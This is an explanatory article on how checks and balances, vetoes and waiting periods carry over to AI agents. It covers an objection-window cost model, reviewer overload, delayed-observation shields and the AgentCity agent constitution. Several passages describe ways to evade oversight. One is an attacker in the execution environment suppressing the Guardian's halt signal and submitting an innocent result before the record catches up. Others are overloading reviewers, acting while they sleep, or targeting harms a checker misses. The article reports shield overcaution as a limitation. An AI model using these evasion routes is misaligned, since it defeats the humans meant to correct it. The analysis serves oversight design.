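# Checks and balances at machine speed: vetoes, waiting periods and AI agents

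## Why human checks and balances depend on time

Separation of powers divides a government's work among separate bodies, usually a legislature that makes rules, an executive that carries them out, and courts that settle disputes about them. Checks and balances are the powers these bodies hold over one another. The best known is the veto, which lets one body stop another's act. James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution, gave the classic reason for separating powers when he defined tyranny as the holding of all three by the same person or group, elected or not. In *Separation of Powers*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) identifies six rules within the phrase, each of which forbids one branch to exercise a power that belongs to another.

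Those six rules apply however long an action takes. A legislature may not try a criminal case, whether the trial would last a year or a minute. But a check works only if there is time to use it. To veto a bill, a president has to learn that it exists, read it (or have staff read it), form a view, and respond while the answer can still change something. Human governments rarely have trouble with this, because the body being checked is about as slow as the body checking it.

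AI agents can break that match. An AI agent is a program, usually running on a language model, that acts on its own to complete a task, for example by running commands, sending messages or moving money. Some researchers have proposed constitutions for groups of agents, in which one agent or group makes the rules, another carries them out and a third judges disputes. Each such agent or group is an agent branch. Agent branches can act at machine speed, which means faster than a person can perceive, understand and respond, anywhere from microseconds to a few seconds. A language model may need several seconds to write out a decision, but the command that carries it out can finish in milliseconds. Wall-clock time is time as the outside world measures it, not the number of steps a machine completes. It passes at the same rate for agents and people, but an agent may take thousands of steps in an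 hour.

How much of a check survives the change of speed depends on what the time was doing there in the first place.

### Where constitutions put the time

Article I, section 7 of the US Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill that both houses of Congress have passed. If the president signs the bill, it becomes law. If the president returns it with objections, it fails unless two thirds of each house vote for it again. If the president does nothing, the bill becomes law when the ten days run out, unless Congress has adjourned and so prevented its return. In that case the bill dies, which is known as a pocket veto.

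The ten days are an objection window, the time between when an act is announced and when it takes effect, during which someone can still stop it. The default on silence is the rule for whether the act proceeds if nobody responds. The American clause allows for both outcomes. If the president does not respond, the bill becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned and cannot receive an objection, in which case the bill fails. The same condition would make sense among machines, which can lose contact with the body that checks them.

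Alexander Hamilton defended the veto in Federalist No. 73, one of the 85 essays that he, Madison and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the Constitution. He argued that a president without a veto could not resist a legislature that tried to strip the office of its powers. He also argued that the veto guards against mistakes caused by haste or shared passion, because the danger of such mistakes shrinks as a measure is examined more often and by people in more varied situations. Hamilton granted that a power to stop bad laws is also a power to stop good ones, but he thought stopping the bad ones was worth losing some good ones. His argument about mistakes depends on repeated examination by different people, so on this argument the president's ten days matter only because a second examination takes time.

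Britain has gone further and reduced the veto of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, mainly to a suspensive veto, which can delay a decision but not block it permanently. Until 1911 the Lords could reject any bill for good. The Parliament Act of that year limited the delay to one month for bills on taxes or spending and about two years for most other public bills, which the elected House of Commons had to pass in three successive sessions. The Parliament Act of 1949 cut the two years to about one and the three sessions to two. In 2004 the Commons used the Acts to ban the hunting of foxes with dogs over the Lords' opposition.

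The Lords kept their full veto over a bill to extend the life of a Parliament beyond five years. A year's delay is adequate protection against most laws because voters can later throw out the people who passed them. The Lords presumably kept the veto here because a law that postpones the election removes that remedy.

Other provisions impose a wait without giving anyone a veto. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution delays any law that changes the pay of members of Congress until after an election (Congressional Research Service, *The Twenty-Seventh Amendment and Congressional Compensation Part 6*, 2023). In 1787 Thomas Jefferson proposed a much broader rule to Madison, requiring a full year between the final text of any bill and the vote on it unless two thirds of both houses agreed to go faster.

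Gersen and Posner (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, call restrictions of this sort timing rules and argue that they do and should serve two purposes. The first is to reduce agency problems, which arise when somebody acts on another's behalf but has interests of their own. Gersen and Posner find such problems both between the legislature and the public and inside the legislature. Members of Congress set their own salaries, for example, and making a pay change wait until after an election gives voters a say before it takes effect. Inside the legislature, party leaders might finish a long bill at midnight and call the vote for nine in the morning, when they know what is in it and ordinary members do not. A compulsory reading period narrows that gap. The second purpose is to correct what Gersen and Posner call deliberative pathologies, the ways in which a group can reason badly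 together. They add that the date on which a law starts shifts benefits and costs between groups. A waiting period therefore favours some groups over others, even when everybody agrees on the law.

The agency argument carries over to AI agents more easily than the deliberation argument does. An AI agent usually acts for a person, who still reads at human speed. It is much less clear whether a group of agents reasons better after waiting.

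### A tempo for each branch

The American founders designed their government to make laws slowly and carry them out quickly. In *Federalist No. 70*, Hamilton argued for an executive of one person because one person acts with "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch", and each additional member dilutes these qualities. In the legislature, he wrote, "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit", because quarrels between parties promote deliberation and restrain the majority. Opposition there has to stop once the legislature has decided, since the resolution is now law, but disagreement inside the executive can obstruct a measure throughout its execution.

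A fast executive also needs some restraint, which Hamilton thought responsibility would provide. When one person is in charge, the public can see whom to blame, whereas members of a council blame one another. But public censure, removal from office and punishment all come after the act. They work by deterring officials or by replacing them with someone who will repair the damage. They do little against an irreversible action, one whose effects nobody can undo without unacceptable effort or harm.

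In *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002), the political theorist William Scheuerman asked what happens to checks and balances when society speeds up. He distinguished three kinds of acceleration: technical processes such as transport and communication run faster, work and economic life undergo far-reaching changes more often, and people fit more activity into a day. Constitutions set each branch's pace for a slower society. Liberal thinkers since Montesquieu have held that a legislature earns its authority by taking its time, and devices such as a second chamber and the executive veto exist partly to slow it down. Scheuerman judges court procedure only moderately less laborious than formal constitutional amendment, whereas everyone expects the executive to act quickly.

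If the executive is the branch best equipped to act quickly, and a fast-changing society rewards quick action, then power will tend to drift to the executive. The executive doesn't have to seize it, because legislators and judges hand it over when the situation seems to demand speed. The Supreme Court did so in 1936, when Justice Sutherland supported wide presidential authority in foreign affairs by pointing to the office's speed and secrecy. Presidents who want more power also gain a motive to exploit or manufacture crises. In a later chapter, *Time and the Separation of Powers* (2024), Scheuerman describes social acceleration as upsetting a finely tuned "clockwork".

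Scheuerman was writing about railways, computers and capitalism, mainly to explain how constitutions change, and he conceded that only systematic empirical research could show whether acceleration has enlarged executive power. He also raised a doubt about his own premises. A modern executive is made up of many competing offices and is often slow. And popular deliberation was slow in Hamilton's day partly because representatives travelled for days to meet and letters took weeks to arrive. Some of the slowness that constitutional theory treats as necessary for careful thought was therefore due to slow travel and mail.

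That doubt matters for branches made up of AI agents. If slowness was mostly a matter of transport and reading speed, a legislature of agents could deliberate as fast as an executive of agents acts, and the balance between deliberation and action would hold at a thousand times the pace. The problem is any part of the delay that never depended on the deliberators, because faster agents would not shorten it.

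### Five things a delay can do

A waiting period can give people time to notice a problem, gather information, organise opposition, calm down, prepare, or leave. In human institutions these functions come together, because one long wait provides all of them.

A reviewer can find some faults mostly by reading the proposed action, such as a clause that contradicts another or a command that would delete the wrong folder. A second agent that reads quickly might need a window of only seconds to find them. Other faults show up only in use. Nobody can see from the text of a new benefits rule that it will drive away the people it was meant for, and the evidence emerges only as people apply and give up. If a human has to notice the problem, the window must also allow for how fast that person works and for the hours they are asleep.

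Faster thinking also speeds up only part of the work of gathering information. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* treats a new law like an investment. A lawmaker who postpones it gives up its benefits in the meantime but avoids committing to a rule that may turn out ineffective or soon obsolete. According to Fagan and Khan, lawmakers in a 2004 model by Parisi and colleagues wait when the costs of making the law cannot be recovered, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the value of the rule grows with time, and its immediate benefits are small. A faster mind changes hardly any of this. It can digest existing information sooner, but it cannot make a pending lawsuit end or next year's harvest come in. Sometimes, however, lawmakers can learn how a rule works only by putting it into force, which favours acting sooner. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* covers this case in an extension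 of its basic model.

The speed at which people can organise opposition depends almost entirely on the outside world. They have to hear of the act, find others who object, agree on a demand and apply pressure, and the strongest form of pressure, an election, happens on a fixed date. Better communications shorten some of these steps, as Scheuerman points out for public debate. Agents could presumably organise against one another in seconds, but the people affected by the act might learn of the dispute only after it was over.

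Calming down is different because it depends on how quickly the decider's own emotions fade. In *Explaining Social Behavior*, Elster (2007) observes that emotions tend to fade quickly, so any obstacle to immediate action can be an effective remedy, and that public authorities count on this when they make people wait before certain important decisions. He adds that people rarely impose such delays on themselves, perhaps because they lack the means. A program that has merely been paused resumes in the same state, with the same mistaken premise. For a branch made up of AI agents, the better remedy is probably the one in Federalist No. 73, more examiners in more varied situations, which depends more on differences among the agents than on time. A wait still helps if a person gave the agent its order in a rage, because that person can calm down.

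The time people need to leave or prepare before a decision takes effect depends only on the outside world. Selling a house, retraining or moving savings takes just as long when the decision is made faster. A court that strikes down a statute sometimes postpones the date its ruling takes effect, and Niblett (2017), in *Delaying declarations of constitutional invalidity*, finds that this can substantially lower the cost of the transition and spare people wasteful investments. However, governments that expect such a grace period take less care to keep their laws constitutional. A distant starting date can also make agreement easier. In *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules*, Fagan builds on a proposal by Daniel Herz-Roiphe and David Singh Grewal for "sunrise" laws, which rests on the idea that lawmakers who reject a painful reform today may accept one that begins later.

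A two-second waiting period might give one agent enough time to find a faulty clause in another agent's rule, but it would be far too short for anyone to campaign against the rule or avoid its effects. Waiting periods serve those purposes too, so the time agents need to deliberate is only part of what a designer has to consider.

### Friction that nobody wrote down

Some of the delay in human government is not written into any constitution. Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* that liberal democracies depend on friction from officials who argue, demand reasons, talk back to superiors and are slow to carry out orders they think are wrong. He says the founders could take this friction for granted because every institution they designed would consist of people. Algorithms that carry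 out orders without resistance remove the friction but leave the formal structure in place. He reserves "algocracy" for systems in which algorithms assist institutions that are still truly human, and coins "algoarchy" for systems in which the points where people could resist are gone.

Alan Rozenshtein's *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) applies this idea to the American presidency. The "unitary executive" is the legal theory that the president must control everything the executive branch does. No president has managed this, because the branch has nearly three million employees, who can misread instructions or quietly stall. Rozenshtein thinks AI could make such control possible, for instance through a model that is trained on the president's speeches and orders and screens every memo in every agency. He suggests that bureaucratic friction, which the theory regards as a defect, may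 be part of what protects Americans from tyranny.

He also describes an invented scenario in which human checks come too late. A foreign AI probes the American power grid at 3:47 a.m. A military AI detects the probe within 30 milliseconds, selects a counterattack in less than a second and disrupts foreign military networks within three minutes of the probe. An officer learns of the completed operation at 3:51, the president at 7:30, and the leaders of Congress later that day from the news.

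This is a story, not a measurement, and part of the loss of control in it happens well before 3:47. The system fires because people had already delegated the authority to it, in a protocol they wrote at human speed. Congress could in principle have demanded to see that protocol. Rozenshtein would answer that classification hides such things from Congress and the courts, and that speed makes the problem worse by presenting both with an accomplished fact. That seems right, but it makes speed only one of the causes. One remedy he considers is a time limit that would end emergency declarations after 30 or 60 days unless somebody renewed them, though he doubts that a president would sign it.

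Livermore values the ability of a person inside the institution to say no, and slowness is a by-product of that ability. He therefore dismisses the usual safeguard of a "human in the loop", because many isolated clerks who click "approve" give only formal control. By the same reasoning, a program that waits ten days and then obeys adds delay but no friction. A second agent with a real power to refuse would come closer, but the Regulatory Review essay leaves little room for one, because Livermore assumes that an algorithm always follows its orders and that an automated system contains nobody to persuade.

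### The case against delay

Complaints about slow government are as old as defences of it, and even Hamilton granted that party quarrels in a legislature sometimes block useful plans. The standard American example is Article V of the Constitution, under which an amendment normally needs the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states. Scheuerman cites a calculation that as few as 13 of the country's 99 state legislative chambers can defeat an amendment. Suffragists, opponents of child labour and supporters of the New Deal welfare state all attacked the procedure. A long wait protects existing arrangements, and the people harmed by them suffer for longer. Franklin Roosevelt, who could have sought an amendment to secure the New Deal, said, "We can no longer afford the luxury of twenty-year lags."

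Constitutional change continued outside Article V, through courts that reinterpreted the text and through the executive. Scheuerman considers these routes less democratic and less clear than the amendment process the founders laid down. A check that takes much longer than people are willing to wait may not restrain them at all, because they find another way to act.

Designers of waiting periods usually make an exception for emergencies. *I agree with Jefferson on Waiting Period for Laws* (Blackman, 2013) revives Jefferson's plan with such an exception. The legislature could not vote on any bill for some number of months, except in an emergency, when it could act at once. An emergency law would lapse after a set number of days unless a supermajority kept renewing it. The expiry date is important because without it, every impatient majority would have a reason to declare an emergency, a temptation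 Scheuerman also sees in executives.

Blackman also argues that the wait would be a minor burden, because major laws often take months or years to implement anyway. This is a good argument for statutes but a poor one for software. A ten-day wait lengthens a two-year reform by little more than one per cent, but it makes an action that a program would finish in one second take about 864,000 times as long. Whoever runs the program will be tempted to use the exception every time.

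Delay can even help the body that a check is meant to restrain. In *The Exploitation of Legal Delay*, the economist David Friedman describes a legislature that passes a law it expects the Supreme Court to reject. Sympathetic lower-court judges uphold the law for a while as the case moves up on appeal, and when the state finally loses, it passes another law that does the same thing in an arguably different way. Opponents of gun control accuse states such as New Jersey of doing this. Although the courts are no slower than usual and eventually rule against the state, the legislature gets its way because its laws are in force while the judges deliberate.

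## When a veto arrives in time: a worked model

A veto protects people only if it takes effect before the act does. A checker, who may be a person or a program, has until the objection window closes to find a reason to object. After that, the act goes ahead. The model below, made for this reference, uses invented numbers to show which improvements to a check are worth having.

### The race and its best window

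Suppose an agent branch proposes an act that is harmful with probability p, and the act proceeds if nobody objects within T hours. A harmful act that proceeds causes a loss of L, and each hour of waiting causes a loss of c. The checker can recognise a share q of harmful acts and finds those at a rate of m per hour, so finding one takes 1/m hours on average. The remaining harmful acts look fine to the checker however long T is.

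With a constant rate of discovery, the chance that a recognisable harm is still undiscovered after T hours is exp(−mT). The expected cost of one act is therefore:

expected cost = cT + (1 − q)pL + qpL exp(−mT)

Here cT is the cost of waiting, (1 − q)pL is the harm that the checker can't recognise, and qpL exp(−mT) is the harm that the checker could have recognised but didn't find in time. An extra hour of waiting always costs c. What it saves is qpLm exp(−mT), which shrinks as T grows because fewer recognisable harms are left to find. The best window is the one at which the two are equal:

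T = (1/m) ln(qpLm/c)

The saving from waiting is greatest at the start, when it is qpLm per hour. If that is no more than c, no wait is worthwhile, because each later minute saves less than the first.

If p = 0.01, L = $100,000 and c = $50, each unchecked act has an expected cost of $1,000. A human checker who can recognise every harm (q = 1) and needs an hour on average (m = 1) should get about three hours (ln 20). A machine checker that recognises 80% of harms (q = 0.8) and needs one second on average (m = 3,600) should get about 11 seconds.

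| Checker | Best window | Cost of waiting | Harm not found in time | Harm never recognised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Human | 3.0 hours | $150 | $50 | $0 | $200 |
| Machine | 11 seconds | $0.15 | $0.01 | $200 | $200 |
| Both | 1.4 hours | $69 | $50 | $0 | $119 |

The human and the machine cost about the same, but for quite different reasons. Nearly all of the machine's $200 comes from harms it never recognises. Making it infinitely fast would save only 17 cents, because speed shortens the wait without helping it recognise more harms. Raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 would save $100. Giving the machine three hours would add $150 and find almost nothing new.

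Using both the machine and the human is better than using either alone, because the human then has to catch only the fifth of harms that the machine misses. This optimistically assumes that people find those harms as easily as the rest.

For a checker with q = 1, the best window lengthens as the checker's average response time rises to about 7.4 hours, then shrinks. A checker who needs 20 hours or more on average gets no window. Public opposition takes weeks or months to form, so a designer who weighed delay this way would abolish that check first, unless L were very large.

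### More acts than anyone can read

So far each act has had its own checker. Now suppose that agents propose 1,000 acts an hour and a team of people can review 30. If acts proceed unless someone vetoes them, 970 (97%) take effect unread. About ten of the 1,000 are harmful, and if the reviewers choose at random which acts to read, nearly all ten go through. If every act needs approval instead, throughput falls to 30 acts an hour.

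Holding unread acts until someone reviews them doesn't help for long. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for reviewing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, caps reviewers' hours in each period. The backlog is what was left from the last period, plus the new work, minus what reviewers can finish within the cap. In the example, it grows by 970 acts an hour and reaches 7,760 after an eight-hour day. The team would need about 259 hours to read them.

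A team that reviews thirty acts an hour may also catch few of the harmful ones. If the team is one person, each act gets two minutes, which at m = 1 is enough to find about 3% of harmful acts. Giving each act the full three hours would take 90 people.

Approvals start to arrive too late well before the team is overloaded. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run, treats requests for human approval as a queue. It compares the expected wait with the time in which someone could still undo the action without much effort or loss. If the wait is longer, the human check is too slow to count as oversight. In the paper's example, the system holds a purchase order of €50,000 or more for up to 600 seconds and refuses it if no manager has answered by then.

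If a single reviewer handles 30 requests an hour on average, the standard queueing formula gives a mean wait of 8 minutes when 24 requests arrive each hour, 18 minutes when 27 arrive and 58 minutes when 29 arrive. The 8-minute mean is within the ten-minute limit, but about 29% of requests at that arrival rate would still wait longer than ten minutes if none timed out.

Tools that save reviewers time may not shorten the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a queue in which AI help lowers the average human time per task but occasionally produces a failure that takes a long time to fix. Those few long jobs delay everything behind them, so the average wait can go up.

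*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The paper would also let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions. This greatly reduces how much reviewers have to read, but the rules that sort the actions are also a checker with a q below 1, and nobody reviews the actions they wrongly let through.

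Sorting can still be safer than sending everything to a person. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews and then becomes steadily less reliable. With a capacity of 25 reviews and a test set of 125 coding-agent actions, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer received every action, and 42% got through when the reviewer received only the riskiest 64%. Turan notes that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that no human subjects took part. He also calls it optimistic to assume that a fresh reviewer is perfectly reliable. Setting q = 1 in the race model is optimistic too.

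### What silence should mean

Besanson requires refusal whenever no reviewer can respond in time, arguing that a check that lets acts through when overloaded stops working when there is most to check. This is persuasive for a €50,000 purchase order, but it isn't a general rule, because the right default depends on the value of the act, which the race model leaves out. An unreviewed act carries an expected harm of pL, or $1,000 in the example. Refusal is clearly right if the act is worth $10 to the people it serves, but refusing an act worth $5,000 loses more than the expected harm it avoids.

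Some actions are also meant to prevent harm. An agent should presumably not have to wait for a sleeping reviewer before it shuts a leaking valve or freezes a stolen account. When a command only stops something and is easy to reverse, the cautious choice is to proceed if no one responds.

Treating silence as refusal protects against a checker who is absent or late, but not against one who reads a harmful act, sees nothing wrong and approves it. It also turns every failure to respond into a veto, so anyone who can keep the checkers busy or cut their connection can stop the agents.

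### Whether the objection gets through

A system can reliably take silence to mean that nobody objects only if every objection sent in time is certain to arrive in time. In distributed computing, the study of machines that cooperate by sending messages, this is part of an assumption called synchrony. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) defines a synchronous system as one with fixed limits, known to the designer in advance, on how long a message can take to arrive and how much faster one processor can run than another. Both limits matter to a veto, because a checker that gets too little computing time misses the deadline, as does one whose message is lost.

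If an objection can take up to D hours to arrive, the checker has only T − D hours to find the harm, and the best window (when waiting is worthwhile at all) becomes D + (1/m) ln(qpLm/c). With a D of 30 seconds, the human's three-hour window hardly changes. The machine's 11-second window becomes worthless if messages take that long, because every objection arrives after the act, and the expected cost goes back to $1,000. Extending the window to 41 seconds restores the protection for an extra 42 cents.

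A margin like that adds very little to the wait, but the designer has to know D. Dwork and colleagues study what happens when such a limit exists but nobody knows it, or when it holds only from some unknown moment on. They reject the obvious fix of picking a limit and treating any machine that misses it as faulty, because if the guess is too low, all the machines could soon count as faulty. A veto system with too short a deadline makes a similar mistake when it counts working checkers that miss the deadline as having consented.

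Dwork and colleagues instead separate safety from termination. Their protocols never let two correct machines reach different decisions, however late the messages are, but they guarantee a decision only if messages eventually start to arrive within the limit. The paper won the 2007 Dijkstra Prize. The citation from DISC, a distributed computing conference, credits it with helping to show that a system can stay safe at all times and make progress in stable periods.

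Their theorems concern agreement among machines, but a designer of vetoes faces the same choice. If every act needs explicit approval, a late message only delays the work. Treating silence as approval keeps the work moving, but an act that somebody opposed can go ahead because the objection arrived late. The president's ten-day rule changes its default when Congress has adjourned, which works because an adjournment is public. An agent that hears nothing, however, can't tell whether its checker has no objection or its network has failed.

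### Checks that work from old information

A checker may also learn of events late, which has much the same effect as objecting slowly. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025), a paper on timed games, treats late perception and late action as interchangeable.

Research on shields gives exact results for this case. A shield is a program that sits between an agent and its surroundings and replaces any action that could lead to a breach of a stated safety rule. To build one, researchers model the situation as a game against the surroundings and look for a strategy that never reaches an unsafe state, even if the surroundings respond in the worst possible way. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) built shields that work with information several steps old. If a car's sensor data is out of date, for example, the shield has to choose an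 action that is safe for every place a pedestrian could have reached since the last reading. The guarantee holds only up to a worst-case delay fixed in advance, so it still depends on the synchrony assumption.

Designing for the worst delay is sound because a controller that can win under one delay can also win under any shorter one, as *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues, 2023) explains. But delay can also leave neither side with a strategy that is sure to win. The paper shows that for any rational probability between 0 and 1, there is a game that a controller playing its best wins with exactly that probability. A delayed veto may therefore be able to guarantee only a probability of success.

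*Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis (2025), proves that whenever the game can be won under the delay, there is a correct shield that interferes no more than any other correct shield has to. It also finds that if the shield keeps no record of the actions already under way, a late check can work only if danger is further away than the delay. This condition no longer applies if the shield keeps a full record.

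Being far from danger doesn't guarantee safety, however. For any delay, Cano Córdoba constructs games in which a position is as far from danger as one likes and still can't be made safe. In the simplest of these games, the surroundings have taken one of two paths, the late information doesn't show which, and the action that is safe on one path is fatal on the other. If the surroundings can only ever do one thing, a shield with a full record can work right next to danger under any delay, because it can calculate what has happened since its latest information. This suggests that whether a late veto over an AI agent works depends more on how predictable the agent is than on how many steps it is from doing damage.

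Maintaining the guarantee under longer delays makes the agent perform worse. In one experiment, a simulated robot collected treasures on a grid while a simulated child chased it, and the shield had to prevent collisions. As the delay rose from zero to three steps, the robot's average score fell from 42.5 to 26.8, and the shield's interventions rose from 90.9 to 122.0 per game of 2,000 steps. In a driving simulator, Cano Córdoba and colleagues found that longer delays made the car brake earlier, often for dangers that never occurred, and that the shields prevented collisions in every scenario tested.

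Cano Córdoba lists overcaution among the method's main limits. Another is that a shield needs a model of everything its surroundings might do, and its behaviour is undefined when something happens that the model doesn't include. A grid with one child on it is easy to model completely, but nobody has a comparable model for an agent that writes software or moves money between companies.

### Linked acts, unknown odds and opponents

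The race model treats acts as independent, so it overstates how well the check works. One mistaken instruction can produce 50 harmful acts at once, and a checker who misses the fault in the first will probably miss it in all of them. Acts that are harmless individually can also cause harm together, like a series of small payments that empties an account. A checker who looks at each payment separately has a q of zero for that harm.

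The model also assumes that the designer knows p. Suppose the designer gives the human checker three hours, the best window for p = 0.01. If p is actually 0.001, the expected cost is about $155 an act, compared with $85 for the best window of 42 minutes. If p is actually 0.1, the cost is about $650, compared with $315 for the best window of 5.3 hours. Underestimating p by a factor of ten therefore adds about $335 an act, while overestimating it by the same factor adds about $70.

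People may be unable to agree on what p measures. Turan had a language model judge the same 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe and the cautious one only 45. The reviewers were simulated, but people with different tolerances for risk would probably disagree too.

The model's most limiting assumption is that nobody is trying to beat the check. An opponent can act when the reviewers are asleep, add to their load until they stop reading carefully, or choose a kind of harm that the checker is known to miss. The machine checker's q is effectively zero for that kind of harm, so its 11 seconds prevent almost none of it, even if it catches 80% of ordinary mistakes. A designer who expects opponents has to plan for the worst act at the worst moment, as the builders of shields do, and an average over ordinary acts is a poor guide to the worst case.

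## Constitutions proposed for AI agents and the clocks they contain

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose a constitution for an economy of AI agents that belong to many different people and companies. Nobody can inspect all of these agents or give them all orders, so the rules sit on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and no single party can rewrite. Each rule is a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that anyone can read and that runs automatically when its conditions are met.

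One proposed constitution has three branches, in which agents make the rules, software carries them out and people judge the results. Human founders write the top-level rules, which agents can't change. Under those rules, agents decide what work to do, at what price and by what deadline. Every agent also has a human owner who pays if it misbehaves. Agents and software can act within seconds, but the people who are supposed to correct them take longer because they need time to read, think and sleep.

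### One proposal, from draft to finished work

The appendices to *AgentCity* follow a small job through the system, someone's request that a program fetch a list of web pages, sort them by topic and compile a report.

An agent first proposes a way to divide the job into tasks, and at least five agents must sponsor the proposal. The agents then deliberate. One of them publishes data on past performance, all of them take a straw poll, and they hold up to three rounds of discussion in random order. Next they vote by ranking all the proposals, and the vote counts only if at least 60% of them take part. Software checks the winner against the constitution on four points, including whether it stays within the budget. Another agent then fills in a standard contract template, and a final automatic check rejects the contract if it doesn't match the approved proposal. All six stages can run without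 a person, except that a human adjudicator must approve the code for high-risk jobs.

Execution has seven stages. Software first assigns each task to a service and confirms that the service's code matches the code its owner registered. The service does the work, then must file a cryptographic fingerprint of its activity log so that nobody can alter the log unnoticed. In the fourth stage, a monitoring program called the Guardian compares the agent's behaviour with its usual pattern. The fifth stage verifies the output, the sixth filters it for constitutional violations, and the seventh records the result and queues the payment.

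People normally get involved at the fifth stage, and only for some tasks. In the example, a mathematical proof is enough to verify the fetched pages. Three services sort the pages independently, and two must agree. A person approves the finished report. The first two tasks have limits of 15 and 20 seconds, while the report has five minutes because a person reviews it. Agents get 15 minutes to bid for the tasks. With these settings, AgentCity takes much longer to make its law than to carry out the automatic part, roughly the balance Hamilton wanted between a legislature and an executive.

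The agents' legislature also chooses which tasks a person verifies. The automatic constitutional check accepts any of the three kinds of verification for any task, so a legislature in a hurry could choose automatic kinds for every task. Human adjudicators can counter this by adding output filters that require a person's approval. Agents set the deadlines for tasks, but the founders require them to allow at least five minutes for any task that needs human review.

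### Deadlines, and what happens when they pass

The appendices describe the procedure in more detail than the main text and give default values for its clocks. Human adjudicators can change these defaults, which include the following:

| Clock | Default | What happens when it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Making a valid proposal | 10 minutes | The session fails |
| Bidding for tasks | 15 minutes | The session continues if every task has a bid and fails if not |
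| Final signatures on the contract | 5 minutes | The session fails |
| Verification by several services | 5 minutes | A late service loses its vote and part of its deposit |
| Human review of an output | At least 5 minutes | A backup group takes over, and the task fails if that group is silent too |
| Recording a result after a failed attempt | Retries after 30 seconds, 2 minutes and 8 minutes | The task fails |
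| Blockchain outage | 30 minutes | The job enters a degraded mode until a person resumes or cancels it |

Silence almost always stops the work, so an overloaded adjudicator in AgentCity causes delay and failed tasks, not unreviewed ones.

Most of these clocks limit how long the system will wait for somebody to act, and don't guarantee anyone time to object. In AgentCity, two agents have to sign the finished contract, one that led the legislative session and one that regulates it, and deployment starts as soon as both have signed. The president's ten days and the House of Lords' year come after the legislature has decided, when outsiders can see exactly what the decision is. An owner in AgentCity who wanted to object to a new contract could read all of it on the blockchain, but it might already be running.

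AgentCity delays a proposal if a suspected voting bloc holds a critical share of the votes on it. Software detects possible blocs by looking for agents whose rankings are suspiciously similar. The delay works like a suspensive veto that a statistical test triggers.

The five-minute limit on final signatures looks hard to reconcile with the human audit of high-risk jobs, which takes place after an agent has written the contract and before the two final signatures. Unless the clock stops during the audit, the adjudicator has at most five minutes to check the code of a high-risk job. Ruan and Zhang allow a human auditor five minutes to inspect a single connection between two services. At that rate, a job with 50 services and 150 connections takes 12.5 hours to audit. Four such jobs take 50 hours to audit, although the jobs might all finish in under two hours.

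They offer these figures as a reason to put the connections on a public blockchain. This solves a real problem, since a company normally can't see inside another company's systems. But an auditor with access to all 150 connections still needs 12.5 hours to read them.

### A freeze that acts before the panel

AgentCity deals with slow adjudicators by freezing a task before they review it. The Guardian can do this without human approval if the agent's behaviour is more than two standard deviations from its usual pattern, if the agent uses tools more than 40 times on the task, or if the task generates more than 120 messages. The case then goes to the Override Panel, a group of human adjudicators who can lift or confirm the freeze.

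A freeze can only stop actions that haven't happened yet. In one of the paper's examples, a service works through eight steps and the Guardian notices something odd at the sixth, after the first five have taken place. If one of those five sent a confidential file to a stranger, the freeze comes too late. The limit of 40 tool uses would not have helped either, because sending a file takes only one.

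The blockchain is also slower than the software it governs. Ruan and Zhang estimate that the official record lags behind events by 250 to 6,200 milliseconds, so they add a local copy of the freeze mechanism that halts the work without waiting for the blockchain. But this copy runs in the same environment as the services it has to stop. An attacker who controls that environment can suppress the halt signal, finish the harmful work and submit an innocent-looking result before the official record catches up. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge this and suggest hardware that can prove which software it is running, but leave that for future work.

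The paper's list of task states gives two ways out of a freeze. An adjudicator can rule that it was a false alarm, in which case the task becomes eligible to run again, or that it was justified, in which case the task fails and the system may reassign it. Both require a person. On that description, a frozen task and any task that depends on its output stay frozen until the panel rules, while unrelated tasks continue. For a report on web pages, this only means a delay. A freeze halfway through replacing a hospital's booking system could leave the hospital with neither the old system nor the new one.

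A slow panel can also let false alarms trigger an emergency stop. Under the Guardian's escalation rule, a stop follows if the Guardian freezes an agent's tasks enough times within 20 minutes, from three times for agents with the worst reputations to six for those with a perfect one. Each freeze counts unless an adjudicator has marked it as a false alarm. A panel that takes an hour to respond can't clear any freezes within the 20 minutes, so it could allow a stop that a quicker panel would have prevented.

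False alarms would probably be common. The paper uses a false-alarm rate of 2.28%, the rate a two-standard-deviation threshold gives if behaviour follows a bell curve. With one check per task, 1,000 harmless tasks an hour would produce about 23 needless freezes. The review team in the previous section's example could handle 30 cases an hour, so false alarms alone would take up about three quarters of its time.

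The panel's safeguards against corruption may slow it down further. To make bribery harder, it needs a quorum of at least five adjudicators, and Ruan and Zhang recommend seven. Suppose each member takes an hour on average to respond, at a constant rate as in the race model, and there are no spare members. Getting all the responses would then take 2.3 hours on average with five members and 2.6 hours with seven.

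### Penalties that come after the act

AgentCity relies on penalties to deter misconduct that the freeze misses. Agents put down a deposit for each task, and the agent's owner loses part of it if the agent is caught cheating. As with Hamilton's single executive, punishment can't undo irreversible damage.

The deposits would have to be large. The prototype's settings deter cheating only when the agent stands to gain less than about ten cents, and Ruan and Zhang say these settings give no real protection. For a job worth $100,000, they calculate that an agent able to steal the full value should deposit about $376,000, because they expect to catch about 80% of cheats and take only a third of the deposit from each. An honest agent gets its money back, but few small operators could afford to deposit that much.

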